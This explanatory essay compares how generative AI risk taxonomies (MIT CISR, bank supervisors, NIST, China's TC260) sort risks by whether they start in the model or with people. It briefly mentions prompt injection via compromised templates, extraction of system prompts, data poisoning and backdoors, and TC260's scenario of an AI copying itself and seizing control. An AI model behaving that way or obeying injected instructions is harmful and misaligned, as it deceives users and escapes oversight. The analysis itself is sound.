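# How generative AI risk taxonomies separate model-origin risks from human-origin risks

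## What it means to sort AI risks by origin

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from existing examples and produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code. A chatbot can invent a court ruling that a lawyer then cites, a fraudster can use a program to imitate someone's voice, and an AI office assistant can show an employee the boss's salary. Companies, standards bodies and researchers have organized such risks into lists called risk taxonomies. Many taxonomies sort risks by whether they start in the model and the system around it or in what people decide to do with them. "Model-origin risk" and "human-origin risk" are umbrella terms for the various names that frameworks give these two categories.

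### Models, systems and roles

A model is a trained network, a program that turns an input into an output and whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training. Most people use models only as part of a system, which combines one or more models with instructions, data connections, tools, safeguards and an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat window, content processing and web access. A system can get worse while its model stays the same, for instance if someone switches off a filter or connects a database full of errors.

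The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user works with it. One company can hold all three roles, or they can be split, as when a bank builds a support chatbot for its customers on another firm's model. The European Union's AI Act defines the roles a little differently. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A law firm whose staff draft briefs with ChatGPT is therefore a deployer under the Act, although in everyday speech it is a user.

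### One output from training data to decision

*Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, 2026) shows where risks enter through the example of a hiring manager who asks a system for a draft job description. The briefing, written for MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (MIT CISR), draws on 62 interviews with executives at 41 organisations.

The chain starts with the training data, which includes millions of job descriptions and résumés, along with the outdated personnel practices and biased wording they contain. Strangers wrote those documents, and the developer's staff chose which sources to collect and what to filter out. The hiring manager's employer had no say in the writing or the selection.

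Training then turns the data into a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and how post-training refines it, partly by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Developers choose the examples and the rewards. The finished model is probabilistic, so the same request can produce a different draft each time. Some drafts will contain hallucinations, which are false content presented as fact. Vendors also update their models, sometimes without adequate notice, and a request that works today may fail after the next update.

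The next input is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer writes and the manager normally never sees. The model often receives a blend of this text, the user's request and the earlier conversation (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*). An overly cautious system prompt can make the job description generic. The deployer may also let the system search internal files. If someone set the access rights on those files carelessly years ago, a question about salary benchmarks may now bring up executive pay. The system has broken no rule, but it has made an old gap in the access rights easy to find.

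The manager's own choices begin with the user prompt, where they decide how much context to give and whether to paste in confidential material. An outsider can interfere here too, through a prompt injection attack. If the manager copies text from a compromised template, hidden instructions in it may change the model's behaviour against the manager's wishes.

At the output step, the model produces a draft job advert without any human decision. The draft looks professional, which makes an invented qualification or an inflated requirement harder to spot. For this reason, some organisations in the interviews bar staff from using generative AI unless they have the expertise to challenge its output. The manager then treats the draft as inspiration, edits it, or posts it unchanged. An invented qualification can put off a good applicant only once it is posted.

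AI agents, which carry out actions by themselves, reduce the number of human steps in this chain. An agent could collect requirements from similar roles, check salary data and post the job ad to several sites without anyone reading it. The human decision is then made earlier, by whoever gave the agent its permissions. Van der Meulen and colleagues warn that such permissions tend to grow task by task, until several agents together make a decision that nobody approved as a whole.

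### Harm, risk and risk source

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) defines harm as a negative event or social development that causes damage or loss to people, property or the environment. Following the AI Act, it defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This definition doesn't specify how to weigh the two. One executive in the MIT CISR interviews thought hallucination was fairly unlikely but still considered it a serious risk because it would be so damaging to the firm.

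Harm also presumes a baseline that the system makes worse, as the US standards agency NIST notes in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). Suppose a health chatbot answers well in English and poorly in Welsh. Whether it harms Welsh speakers depends on whether the comparison is with English speakers or with having no chatbot. NIST avoids this dispute by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without AI.

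A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. For Gipiškis and colleagues, risk sources come before harms in the causal chain and can be technical faults, human actions, failures to act, or safeguards that do not work. The hiring example combines two risk sources, the invented qualification and the decision to post without reading, and the applicant loses out only when both occur.

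Sorting AI risks by origin means grouping them by what causes them. The main alternative is to group them by the resulting harm, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes both approaches. Shelby and colleagues (2023) group harms by what people suffer, with categories such as allocative harm (for example, losing out on a job or a loan) and poor quality of service. Yampolskiy (2016) groups risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were caused on purpose, and whether they were caused before or after deployment.

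The two methods can classify the same event very differently. If someone's private medical details are exposed, the model may have memorised them from its training data and repeated them when an attacker questioned it. It may also have inferred them by combining scattered facts, none of which was private by itself. An employee may have pasted them into a public chatbot, or a search connection may have pulled them from a badly protected file. A taxonomy of harms would put all these cases under "privacy", while a taxonomy of origins would divide them into several entries. The remedies also differ, since cleaning the training data wouldn't stop an employee from pasting private details into a chatbot. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, lists four mechanisms by which sensitive information leaks and tests two of them, disclosure and memorisation, with different probes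 and severity scales.

False information can likewise be accidental or deliberate. NIST separates misinformation, which people spread unintentionally, from disinformation, which they spread to deceive or do harm. The same fabricated article could be either, and its text alone would not show which.

Many published lists mix the origins of risks with the harms they cause. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* criticizes catalogues that put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side, although the first is a mechanism, the second a harm and the third a root cause. NIST openly labels its twelve risks by outcome, object or source, whichever fits. Mixed labels are workable in a list of things to watch, but they become a problem when someone counts the entries for models and for people and concludes that most AI risk comes from one or the other.

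### What a taxonomy is for, and how to judge one

At its simplest, a risk taxonomy is a checklist that makes safety engineers less likely to overlook something, which is how Gipiškis and colleagues intend theirs. A taxonomy can also give different organisations a common vocabulary. One that sorts risks by origin may also give some indication of who could act on them.

In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) proposed that a useful taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Later work still applies these criteria, but they are subjective, as Nickerson and colleagues acknowledged, and researchers sometimes use them to judge their own taxonomies. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) classifies people who might misuse AI using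 six dimensions and 29 tiers, and the researchers who developed this taxonomy were also the ones who judged it concise. Four more specific tests apply to taxonomies that sort risks by origin.

*An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, and within each dimension no object may have more than one characteristic. If "origin" is a dimension with the values "model" and "human", every risk that originates in both breaks this rule. Overlap between categories is also hard to measure. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a taxonomy of workplace-agent risks, compares the vocabulary of its category descriptions and reports an average similarity of 0.01. This shows that the descriptions use different words, but two categories with no words in common can still both fit the same incident.

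*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in company annual reports, shows one way to check whether a taxonomy covers every risk. A language model labelled 100 mentions of AI risk in its own words, without seeing the study's ten fixed categories. It succeeded with 96 and produced 107 labels, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes, none of which required a new category. The check is limited because four of the ten categories never appeared in the sample and companies disclose only what they choose to. Any scheme can also be made complete by adding an "other" category, but that category gives no information about the risks in it.

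To test whether people apply a taxonomy consistently, researchers can have two people sort the same cases separately and compare the results. Frequent disagreement means that the definitions leave too much to the sorter's judgment. Taxonomies of origin seem especially prone to this problem because incident descriptions usually make the damage clear but leave the sorter to guess the cause.

Piorkowski and colleagues, at IBM, find that taxonomies define risks adequately but give little guidance on which ones matter for a particular use. Occasional errors in summarising documents may be a small risk for film reviews and a large one for contracts, and hallucination may not matter at all when brainstorming a story. They add that knowledge of how a system was developed is spread across data specialists, engineers and outside suppliers, and that a company which licenses a model often gets only documentation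 and public test scores. Correctly labelling a risk "model-origin" is therefore of limited help to a buyer who cannot inspect the model.

### Hallucination

Hallucination is the standard example of a risk that comes from the model. NIST prefers the word "confabulation", and some commenters on its document objected that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination: factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge of the world, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the text or instructions the user supplied.

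Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pre-training. They prove that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones, and that the error rates are linked:

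error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model errs when its probabilities are used to sort an even mix of valid and false statements. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that tends to be small after pre-training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday often enough can only guess. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a freshly pre-trained model can be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every sentence in the training data is true.

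The second part explains why later training does not remove the fault. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date has an expected score of 0.1 if it guesses and zero if it abstains. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would have an expected score of −0.8, and abstaining would score higher. Developers tune their models to do well on the existing tests, so the models keep guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews two further explanations. Xu and colleagues (2024) prove, within a formal model of computation, that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Other research points to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

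Hallucinations have become rarer but have not disappeared. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on programming tasks and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the software packages they mentioned did not exist. The rate for the best model of 2024 was 3.59%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, measured how models respond to factual questions they fail to answer correctly. Two of the three frontier models tested almost always guessed, while all six Jais models mostly said they did not know. How often a model guesses therefore depends at least partly on how its developer trains it.

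### The trouble with "origin"

If Kalai and colleagues are right, hallucination, the standard example of a model-origin risk, persists because of the people who design tests and the people who train models to pass them. Biased job descriptions can also be traced to people, first to the developer who selected the training data and then to the employers who wrote the advertisements. Risk sources come before harms, but they have earlier causes of their own, and for any model those causes include human decisions.

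People in different roles can accurately trace the same harm to different origins. In a Delaware case, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken rules of professional conduct over a brief containing legal authorities that AI had invented, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. To the attorneys, the AI produced the invented authorities. The developer could trace them to its own choices about data and rewards. The court dealt with a brief that lawyers had signed and filed.

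The boundary between making a model and using one also shifts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so a company that licenses a model and then trains it further on its own documents goes from customer to developer. Any bias those documents introduce is in the model's weights, where a technical test would find it, but it results from the company's choice about how to use the product.

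The meaning of "model-origin" therefore depends on which point in the chain is chosen, since everything before that point counts as part of the model. The main frameworks use different points. MIT CISR looks at what an adopting organisation controls. Government frameworks such as NIST's distinguish technical malfunction from misuse. The AI Risk Repository, a database of published risks, records who acted and whether anyone intended the harm.

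## Risks that come with the technology and risks an organisation creates

An employer that licenses a model decides who uses it and for what, but cannot change what it learned in training. Van der Meulen and colleagues at MIT CISR based a risk classification on this difference in control.

Embedded risks come with the technology and the models an organisation adopts. They exist before the organisation decides how to deploy them, and it does not fully control these risks. They depend on the quality of the training data, the behaviour of the model, and changes in performance after a vendor's update. Enacted risks arise from how an organisation chooses to deploy, configure and use generative AI. Van der Meulen and colleagues list six such choices: how to write system prompts, what data staff may put in their prompts, what safeguards to set up against attacks, whether someone must verify an output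 before acting on it, what permissions to give agents, and which uses are appropriate.

### The interviews behind the classification

The researchers held their 62 interviews in the first half of 2025 with data and technology executives, all members of an MIT CISR advisory board. Member organisations such as JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Caterpillar fund the centre, so the sample probably leans towards large companies with specialist data staff.

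Interviews like these can show that a problem exists somewhere and how a company reacted to it. One executive recalled assuming that the company's data was good and all in one place, then spending "inordinate amounts of time" making it usable. This is decent evidence that company data causes trouble in practice, but it does not show how often, and the briefing does not count how many executives raised each risk. No one compared companies that followed the briefing's advice with those that did not.

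Executives also hear mostly about failures that somebody reports to them. A buyer who sees only a bad output may struggle to tell a fault in the model from a fault in the company's own set-up, and interviews alone cannot settle which it was. Ordinary staff and job applicants, who would bear much of the harm in the hiring example, did not take part. The researchers made up the hiring manager as an illustration. They collected their material while companies were still exploring agents, so their warnings about many agents working together are probably based on less experience than their other warnings.

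### Sorting the hiring example

Van der Meulen and colleagues go through the components of the hiring example before they introduce the two types of risk, and they leave some components unlabelled. The table marks an assignment "stated" if they make it themselves and "inferred" if it only follows from their definitions. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.

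| Component | What can go wrong | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outdated or biased hiring norms | Embedded | Stated |
| Foundation model | Hallucination, or changed behaviour after an update | Embedded | Stated |
| User prompt | Confidential data in the request | Enacted | Stated |
| User prompt | A request too vague to give a useful draft | Enacted | Inferred |
| System prompt | A bad instruction that affects every draft | Enacted | Stated |
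| Output | An invented qualification in the draft | Embedded, in most cases | Inferred |
| Use | Posting the draft without checking it | Enacted | Stated |
| Company data | Poor records or loose access rights | Enacted | Inferred |
| Agents | Permissions that are too broad | Enacted | Stated |
| Agents | A model that misreads its task | Embedded | Inferred |

Risks from training data and the foundation model are easy to classify as coming with the technology, because the employer inherits both. Nobody can fully see how the model arrives at an answer, so the employer can hardly diagnose an error, let alone correct it. The employer's knowledge of what it has bought may also soon be outdated. One executive described a model provider that forbids its staff to show customers a slide deck more than 48 hours old, because the information in it would no longer be current.

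The hiring manager enters the user prompt, but the choice that counts under the definition is the employer's rule about what staff may paste in. If the employer has a clear rule and the manager breaks it, the definition does not directly settle whether the risk is enacted. The risk can still count as enacted because the employer could have blocked confidential data by technical means and chose not to. Prompt injection poses a similar difficulty because it starts with an attacker, who is part of neither the technology nor the organisation. Van der Meulen and colleagues deal with it through the employer's choice of safeguards.

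The system prompt is an enacted risk because the employer designs it, and a badly designed one can cause errors across the whole organisation at once. Users can also sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden instructions, which lets competitors copy them and helps attackers get around them. How easily users can do this depends on the model, but the employer decides whether to put trade secrets in the prompt. If the employer bought a finished hiring tool, however, the supplier probably wrote the prompt, and a bad instruction in it is then an embedded risk for the employer.

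Errors in the output are harder to classify. An invented qualification could be a hallucination that comes from the model, and so an embedded risk, but the employer may have helped to cause it, because van der Meulen and colleagues note that a poor system prompt can also lead to hallucinations. The sentence in the draft would look the same either way, so someone would have to run the request again with a different system prompt and see whether the error goes away. Even that test is uncertain with a model that gives different answers to identical requests.

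Use is enacted, since the employer decides whether anyone has to check a draft before it goes out.

Company data enters through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches internal files. The risk from the messy salary records and careless access rights seems better labelled enacted than embedded, because the employer can clean up its own records and chose to connect them to the model. The risk still fits part of the definition of embedded risk, since these problems existed before the employer decided anything about AI.

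Van der Meulen and colleagues describe granting permissions to agents as an enacted risk. The gradual growth of those permissions, which they call "autonomy creep", is harder to classify because no single person chooses how much power the agents end up with. It counts as enacted only if failing to revisit old decisions is a kind of choice. That reading is reasonable, since only people inside the organisation could revisit those decisions.

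### What each type calls for

Van der Meulen and colleagues argue that an organisation cannot eliminate embedded risks but can manage them through its dealings with vendors. They recommend selecting vendors carefully, evaluating models independently, and writing contracts that require transparency and notice of changes. They especially emphasise regular contact. One executive said that AI had led the company to meet its vendors quarterly to discuss their plans, which it had never done so actively before.

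Enacted risks call for internal governance and technical controls, according to Stackpole's *Where to look for generative AI risks*, an article for MIT's business school. A follow-up briefing, *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), sorts the means of governance into principles, policies, people, processes and platforms. A principle might be that no decision is fully automated, and a policy turns such a principle into an enforceable rule. A platform can apply some rules automatically, for example by masking personal details before a prompt reaches the model. More controls do not always help. At a financial firm given the pseudonym FinCo, slow approvals drove staff back to unapproved tools.

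Some measures apply to both types of risk. The organisation should list every generative AI tool it uses, along with the model behind each tool, the data the tool can access, who may use it and when a human must review its output. It should also make someone responsible for assessing each tool's risks, and log prompts, outputs and human interventions.

An organisation can use its own controls to manage risks that come with the technology. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a healthcare organisation that placed its own software in front of its language models to record every interaction, filter out policy violations and analyse outputs for hallucinations. Hallucination is an embedded risk, so a company can't remove the cause, but it can often catch the error before it does any damage.

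### Where control gives no clear answer

Part of the risk that comes with a model depends on which vendor the organisation chooses. Suppose an employer chooses the cheaper of two models, which invents qualifications twice as often as the other. Some of the risk was unavoidable because every model on offer hallucinates to some degree, but the extra errors result from the employer's purchasing decision. Van der Meulen and colleagues implicitly accept this when they recommend careful vendor selection as a response to embedded risk, because selection could not help if the risk were wholly outside the buyer's control.

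Model updates can cause faults that are hard to classify as either embedded or enacted. Suppose the employer writes and thoroughly tests a system prompt in March that makes every job advert include a salary range. In June the vendor updates the model, and some drafts start to omit the range. The employer has changed nothing, and the briefing counts such drift as embedded. Yet embedded risks are supposed to exist before any decision about deployment, and this fault appeared three months after it. One could answer that the risk existed from the day the employer signed the contract, because the employer was exposed to updates from then on. But the employer decides whether to test the drafts again after an update. If it doesn't, and an advert goes out in July without a salary range, the omission has both an embedded cause and an enacted one.

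The labels also depend on which organisation is classifying the risk. For example, a developer may train a model, a software firm may turn it into a hiring tool, and an employer may license the tool. Biased training data is an embedded risk for the software firm and the employer, but the developer chose that data. Calling the developer's choice "enacted" stretches the term a little, because the definition covers deploying, configuring and using AI but not training it. The tool's system prompt is an embedded risk for the employer and an enacted risk for the software firm. If all three companies listed their risks, the same bias could appear under different labels, so the combined lists would not show how much AI risk comes from models and how much from people.

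Control is also a matter of degree. A large bank may be able to negotiate several weeks' notice of updates, while a small shop accepts the vendor's standard terms. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers decides when to change versions, so it avoids drift from vendor updates. The same model can therefore bring more embedded risk to one customer than to another.

The classification is still useful as a management tool. Managers need to know what their own organisation can fix and what it has to raise with a supplier, so a risk's label should change with the organisation. This makes the classification much less useful for comparing incidents across an industry, because everyone would first have to agree on whose control determines the label.

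### Errors and incorrect use in bank supervision

US bank supervisors made a related distinction long before generative AI, for statistical models such as those that score loan applicants. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, better known as SR 11-7. The guidance defines model risk as the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on model results that are wrong or misused, and it traces this risk to two main causes.

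One cause is fundamental error. A model may give inaccurate results because of a mistake in its theory, sample, calculations or code, or because its input data is wrong. The other cause is incorrect or inappropriate use, and the Federal Reserve's letter added misunderstanding of a model's limitations and assumptions to this category. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict defaults on city mortgages. The model contains an error if a programmer accidentally drops late payments from the data. Even if the model is sound, using it to price farm loans would be incorrect use. The supervisors also counted cases in which changes in markets or customers take a model outside its intended setting, even if the bank keeps using it in the same way.

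This distinction does not depend on who controls the model. A programming error gets the same label whether the bank wrote the code or bought it. MIT CISR's two categories have no obvious place for the bank's own programming error, because the bank did not adopt the faulty model from anyone and made the mistake while building it, not while deploying or using it. The Federal Reserve and OCC still expected a bank that relied on vendors to choose models that suited its size and business and to make sure they were appropriate for the intended use.

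At the time, supervisors thought the way models were used was the bigger problem. In an OCC news release (2011), senior official Mark Levonian compared models to cars, since drivers cause most accidents. He said that many model-related problems in recent years had come from improper use or weak internal governance, not from failures of the models themselves. The release includes no figures to support this.

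Separating error from incorrect use requires a standard for what the model should do. The 2011 guidance measures error against the model's design objective and intended business uses. A mortgage model has a fairly definite objective, but a general-purpose language model can draft emails, summarise contracts and answer customers' questions, and its developer may not have had a bank in mind. If it misstates a loan term, one person can call that an error and another can say the bank should not have used it for loan terms. The 2011 definition of a model also required a quantitative output, so a chatbot that writes prose did not fit it well.

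### Model and non-model risks in banks

Seven researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo nevertheless applied the 2011 approach to generative AI. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the heightened risks into model risks and non-model risks. The model risks are data and privacy, explainability, performance and hallucination, fairness and toxicity, and usage. The non-model risks cover reputation, regulation and law, third parties, technology, cybersecurity and effects on staffing.

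Usage risk is the danger that staff use a general-purpose model beyond the purposes the bank has approved. It falls under model risk even though its cause is human, and MIT CISR would call it enacted. This placement follows the 2011 guidance, which already listed incorrect use as one of the two causes of model risk. Third-party risk falls on the non-model side, although it covers problems that come with the product, such as copyrighted material that the model may use. MIT CISR would probably call that embedded.

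Leaks of confidential data can be either model or non-model risks. If a bank exposes confidential data by adapting a model with its own documents, Bhattacharyya and colleagues classify the leak as a model risk. If the leak happens because a cloud provider processes the data, they classify it as a third-party risk. The two leaks would make little difference to the customers affected, but different specialists at the bank would have to prevent them. This division of work may well explain the whole split between model and non-model risks. The paper is mainly about the duties of a bank's model risk management team, and the model risks are broadly the ones that such a team can test for before approving a model. The non-model list also mixes sources of risk, such as third parties, with consequences, such as damage to reputation, so a hallucination in a letter to a customer could easily end up on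 both lists.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on which Bhattacharyya and colleagues built their framework, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text describes model risk as depending on a model's inherent risk, exposure, purpose and use, and no longer names error and incorrect use as the two main causes. Inherent risk covers complexity, assumptions and the quality of the inputs. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for instance, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier. Exposure and purpose together make up "materiality", and more material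 models warrant more oversight.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept part of the old distinction. They still warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it. They also observe that similar models may present different risks at different banks, which makes it hard to treat risk as a property of the model alone. They acknowledge that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand and validate the models it buys.

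For generative AI, however, the most important change is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies told banks to use their general risk management to choose suitable controls. The guidance is also less strict than its predecessor. In 2011 the OCC expected all national banks to consider the guidance and change their practices where necessary. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision, states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply, and that the guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

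Regulators gave the public more time in November to comment on proposed guidance for how banks should manage risks from outside companies (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The guidance was not yet final, but it would be relevant to many of the risks that MIT CISR calls embedded.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap on generative AI with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The US government now uses the term "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework also covers ordinary tools. It sets no requirements for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Examiners may still draw on model risk management principles, adapted to systems that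 give varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously.

The OCC (2026) treats failure and misuse together and does not ask examiners to sort risks by origin. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's "failure or misuse" grow. The severity of the possible outcome, the power to act that the bank has handed over, and how closely people supervise the system matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

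## Technical flaws and human use in government frameworks

Whether a risk counts as embedded or enacted depends on which organisation is classifying it. That suits a company managing its own risks, but government agencies write for developers, deployers and users at once, so a label that changes with the reader is of little use to them. Agencies in the United States, China and Germany instead classify risks by source. They separate faults in the technology from what people do with it, much as the 2011 bank guidance separated a model's errors from its incorrect use.

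By this criterion, an invented qualification in a job advert is a technical fault, regardless of who supplied or bought the model. But the three agencies understand "source" differently, so some risks fall into a different category in each framework.

### NIST's optional grouping

NIST says generative AI risks vary in four ways: by source, by scope (one model, one application or a whole ecosystem), by the stage of a system's life at which they arise, and by how quickly the harm appears. The source can be the design, training or operation of the model itself. It can also be human behaviour, including abuse, misuse and "unsafe repurposing", whether or not anyone means harm. An employee who starts using a writing assistant to check drug doses, for example, would be repurposing it unsafely without bad intent. Risks can also come from the interaction between a person and a system, as when someone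 becomes emotionally attached to a chatbot.

When NIST published a draft of its risk list in April 2024, it asked the public whether to sort the risks into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks. The final version of July 2024 leaves its twelve risks unsorted and gives this grouping in a footnote, as "one possible way" for organisations to categorise them further. NIST derived the grouping partly from an early edition of what is now the *International AI Safety Report*.

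| Group | Risks that NIST places in it |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks (malfunction) | Data privacy; confabulation; harmful bias and homogenization; dangerous or violent recommendations; value chain and component integration |
| Misuse by humans (malicious use) | Data privacy; CBRN information or capabilities; human-AI configuration; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; information security |
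| Ecosystem or societal risks (systemic risks) | Data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property |

CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "Value chain and component integration" means building a system from outside parts, such as purchased data, that are untraceable or not properly vetted. "Information integrity" mainly covers content that blurs fact and fiction or feeds disinformation campaigns.

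Data privacy appears in all three groups. NIST says only that some risks cut across the categories, but the privacy problems in its April draft suggest why privacy does. These problems include leaks of memorised details and inferences from scattered facts. In one case, attackers got language models to reveal phone numbers, conversations and identification codes, some of which had appeared in just one training document. Developers also collect personal data from millions of public sources, usually without disclosing which ones, so most people can't find out whether they are affected.

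NIST lists these problems under the same name in each group, so a company that records "data privacy" as a technical risk still has to specify which privacy problem it means. Even then, the phone numbers would be hard to assign to one group, because the leak required both a model that had memorised them and an attacker who prompted it in the right way.

Human-AI configuration is the oddest entry under misuse. NIST defines it as arrangements or interactions that can lead people to treat a system as human, distrust it without good reason, rely on it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. A hiring manager who posts a draft advert unread because it looks professional is relying on the system too much. NIST groups this under misuse, which it also calls "malicious use" in the footnote, even though the manager means no harm and is using the tool for its intended purpose.

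The April draft offers a likely explanation for why the footnote lists over-reliance under misuse. In that draft, NIST still defined human-AI configuration to include "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans", along with misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final definition omits all of this, and the wording about abuse and misuse now appears in the description of human behaviour as a source of risk. Over-reliance may therefore have been grouped with misuse because the two once shared an entry. The footnote also uses the April name "dangerous or violent recommendations" for a risk that NIST had by then renamed "dangerous, violent, or hateful content", which suggests that its writer was working from the older list. Over-reliance would fit better under the interaction between people and systems, but the footnote has no such group.

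Some other placements are debatable too. NIST defines both violent content and obscene content partly as "eased production of and access to" such material, yet it calls the first a technical risk and the second misuse. People can deliberately request violent propaganda, and an image generator can produce sexual content that nobody requested. Perhaps NIST was thinking of a chatbot that recommends self-harm unprompted and a person who requests a fake nude image of a classmate. NIST also classifies poor vetting of suppliers, part of the value chain risk, as technical, although it is a failure by a purchasing department.

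NIST also had difficulty saying what makes a fault technical. In April it wrote that confabulations were "not an inherent flaw of language models themselves" but a result of pre-training to predict the next word. By July it called them "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". Both versions attribute false statements to how developers build models, so they seem to differ on whether a predictable by-product of a design is a flaw. NIST also notes that the risk may arise when users believe the false content and act on it, which puts part of the cause outside the model.

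The grouping has no category for a model that pursues its own goals. NIST limited the profile to risks that had evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This may be why misalignment and deception disappeared from the list between April and July. NIST said it would add risks in future revisions as evidence emerged.

### China's inherent and application risks

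TC260, China's main AI standards committee, based its whole framework on the distinction between technology and use. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards only four months after the framework's first version.

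TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 13 inherent risks and 13 application risks. The inherent risks concern models and algorithms, data, and AI systems. They include outputs that nobody can explain, bias, hallucination, badly labelled training data and weaknesses in computing infrastructure. The application risks concern cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. They include staff typing trade secrets into a chatbot, criminals using AI to write phishing emails, help with weapons of mass destruction, and propaganda. TC260 traces the risks as a whole to "inherent technical flaws as well as misuse, abuse, and malicious use", and misuse here covers careless staff as well as criminals.

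In the Chinese text of the latest version, the word that TC260 translates as "inherent" literally means "arising from within", and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) translates it as "endogenous". But several of the inherent risks in version 1.0 arise from outside, such as attackers misleading a model with specially crafted inputs, stealing its parameters, poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor (a hidden flaw that lets them manipulate the system later). TC260 also classes as inherent the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software.

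TC260 also classes risks from developers' own decisions as inherent, including the collection of personal data without consent and biases that people introduce "either intentionally or unintentionally" while designing an algorithm. A programmer who deliberately builds in discrimination therefore creates an inherent risk, while an official who uses AI to label and discriminate against groups of people creates an application risk.

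Loss of control is misplaced in the other direction. TC260 describes a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The danger comes from how the AI behaves, not from anyone using it for a bad purpose, but TC260 lists it as an application risk, under ethics. TC260 also classes flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it as an application risk, although these flaws are in the model before anybody reuses it.

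These placements make more sense if TC260 is read as dividing inherent risks by the part of the technology that is weak or under attack, and application risks mostly by the area of life that suffers. A poisoned dataset then belongs under data, whoever poisoned it, and a machine that seizes power belongs under ethics because of what it threatens. This reading also explains why some risks appear twice. Hallucination is an inherent risk because it makes output unreliable, and an application risk because it can cause accidents in areas such as self-driving and medical diagnosis. Bias and data leaks also appear in both halves. The result is close to the mixture of causes and harms that makes the risks in many lists hard to count.

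TC260 also matches one set of technical measures to inherent risks and another to application risks, but some measures address risks in the other category. It classes help with weapons of mass destruction as an application risk, yet lists keeping sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical material out of the training data as a measure for inherent risks. The measure that protects a running model from tampering is in the set for applications, although tampering is an inherent risk.

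### Derivative risks and later versions

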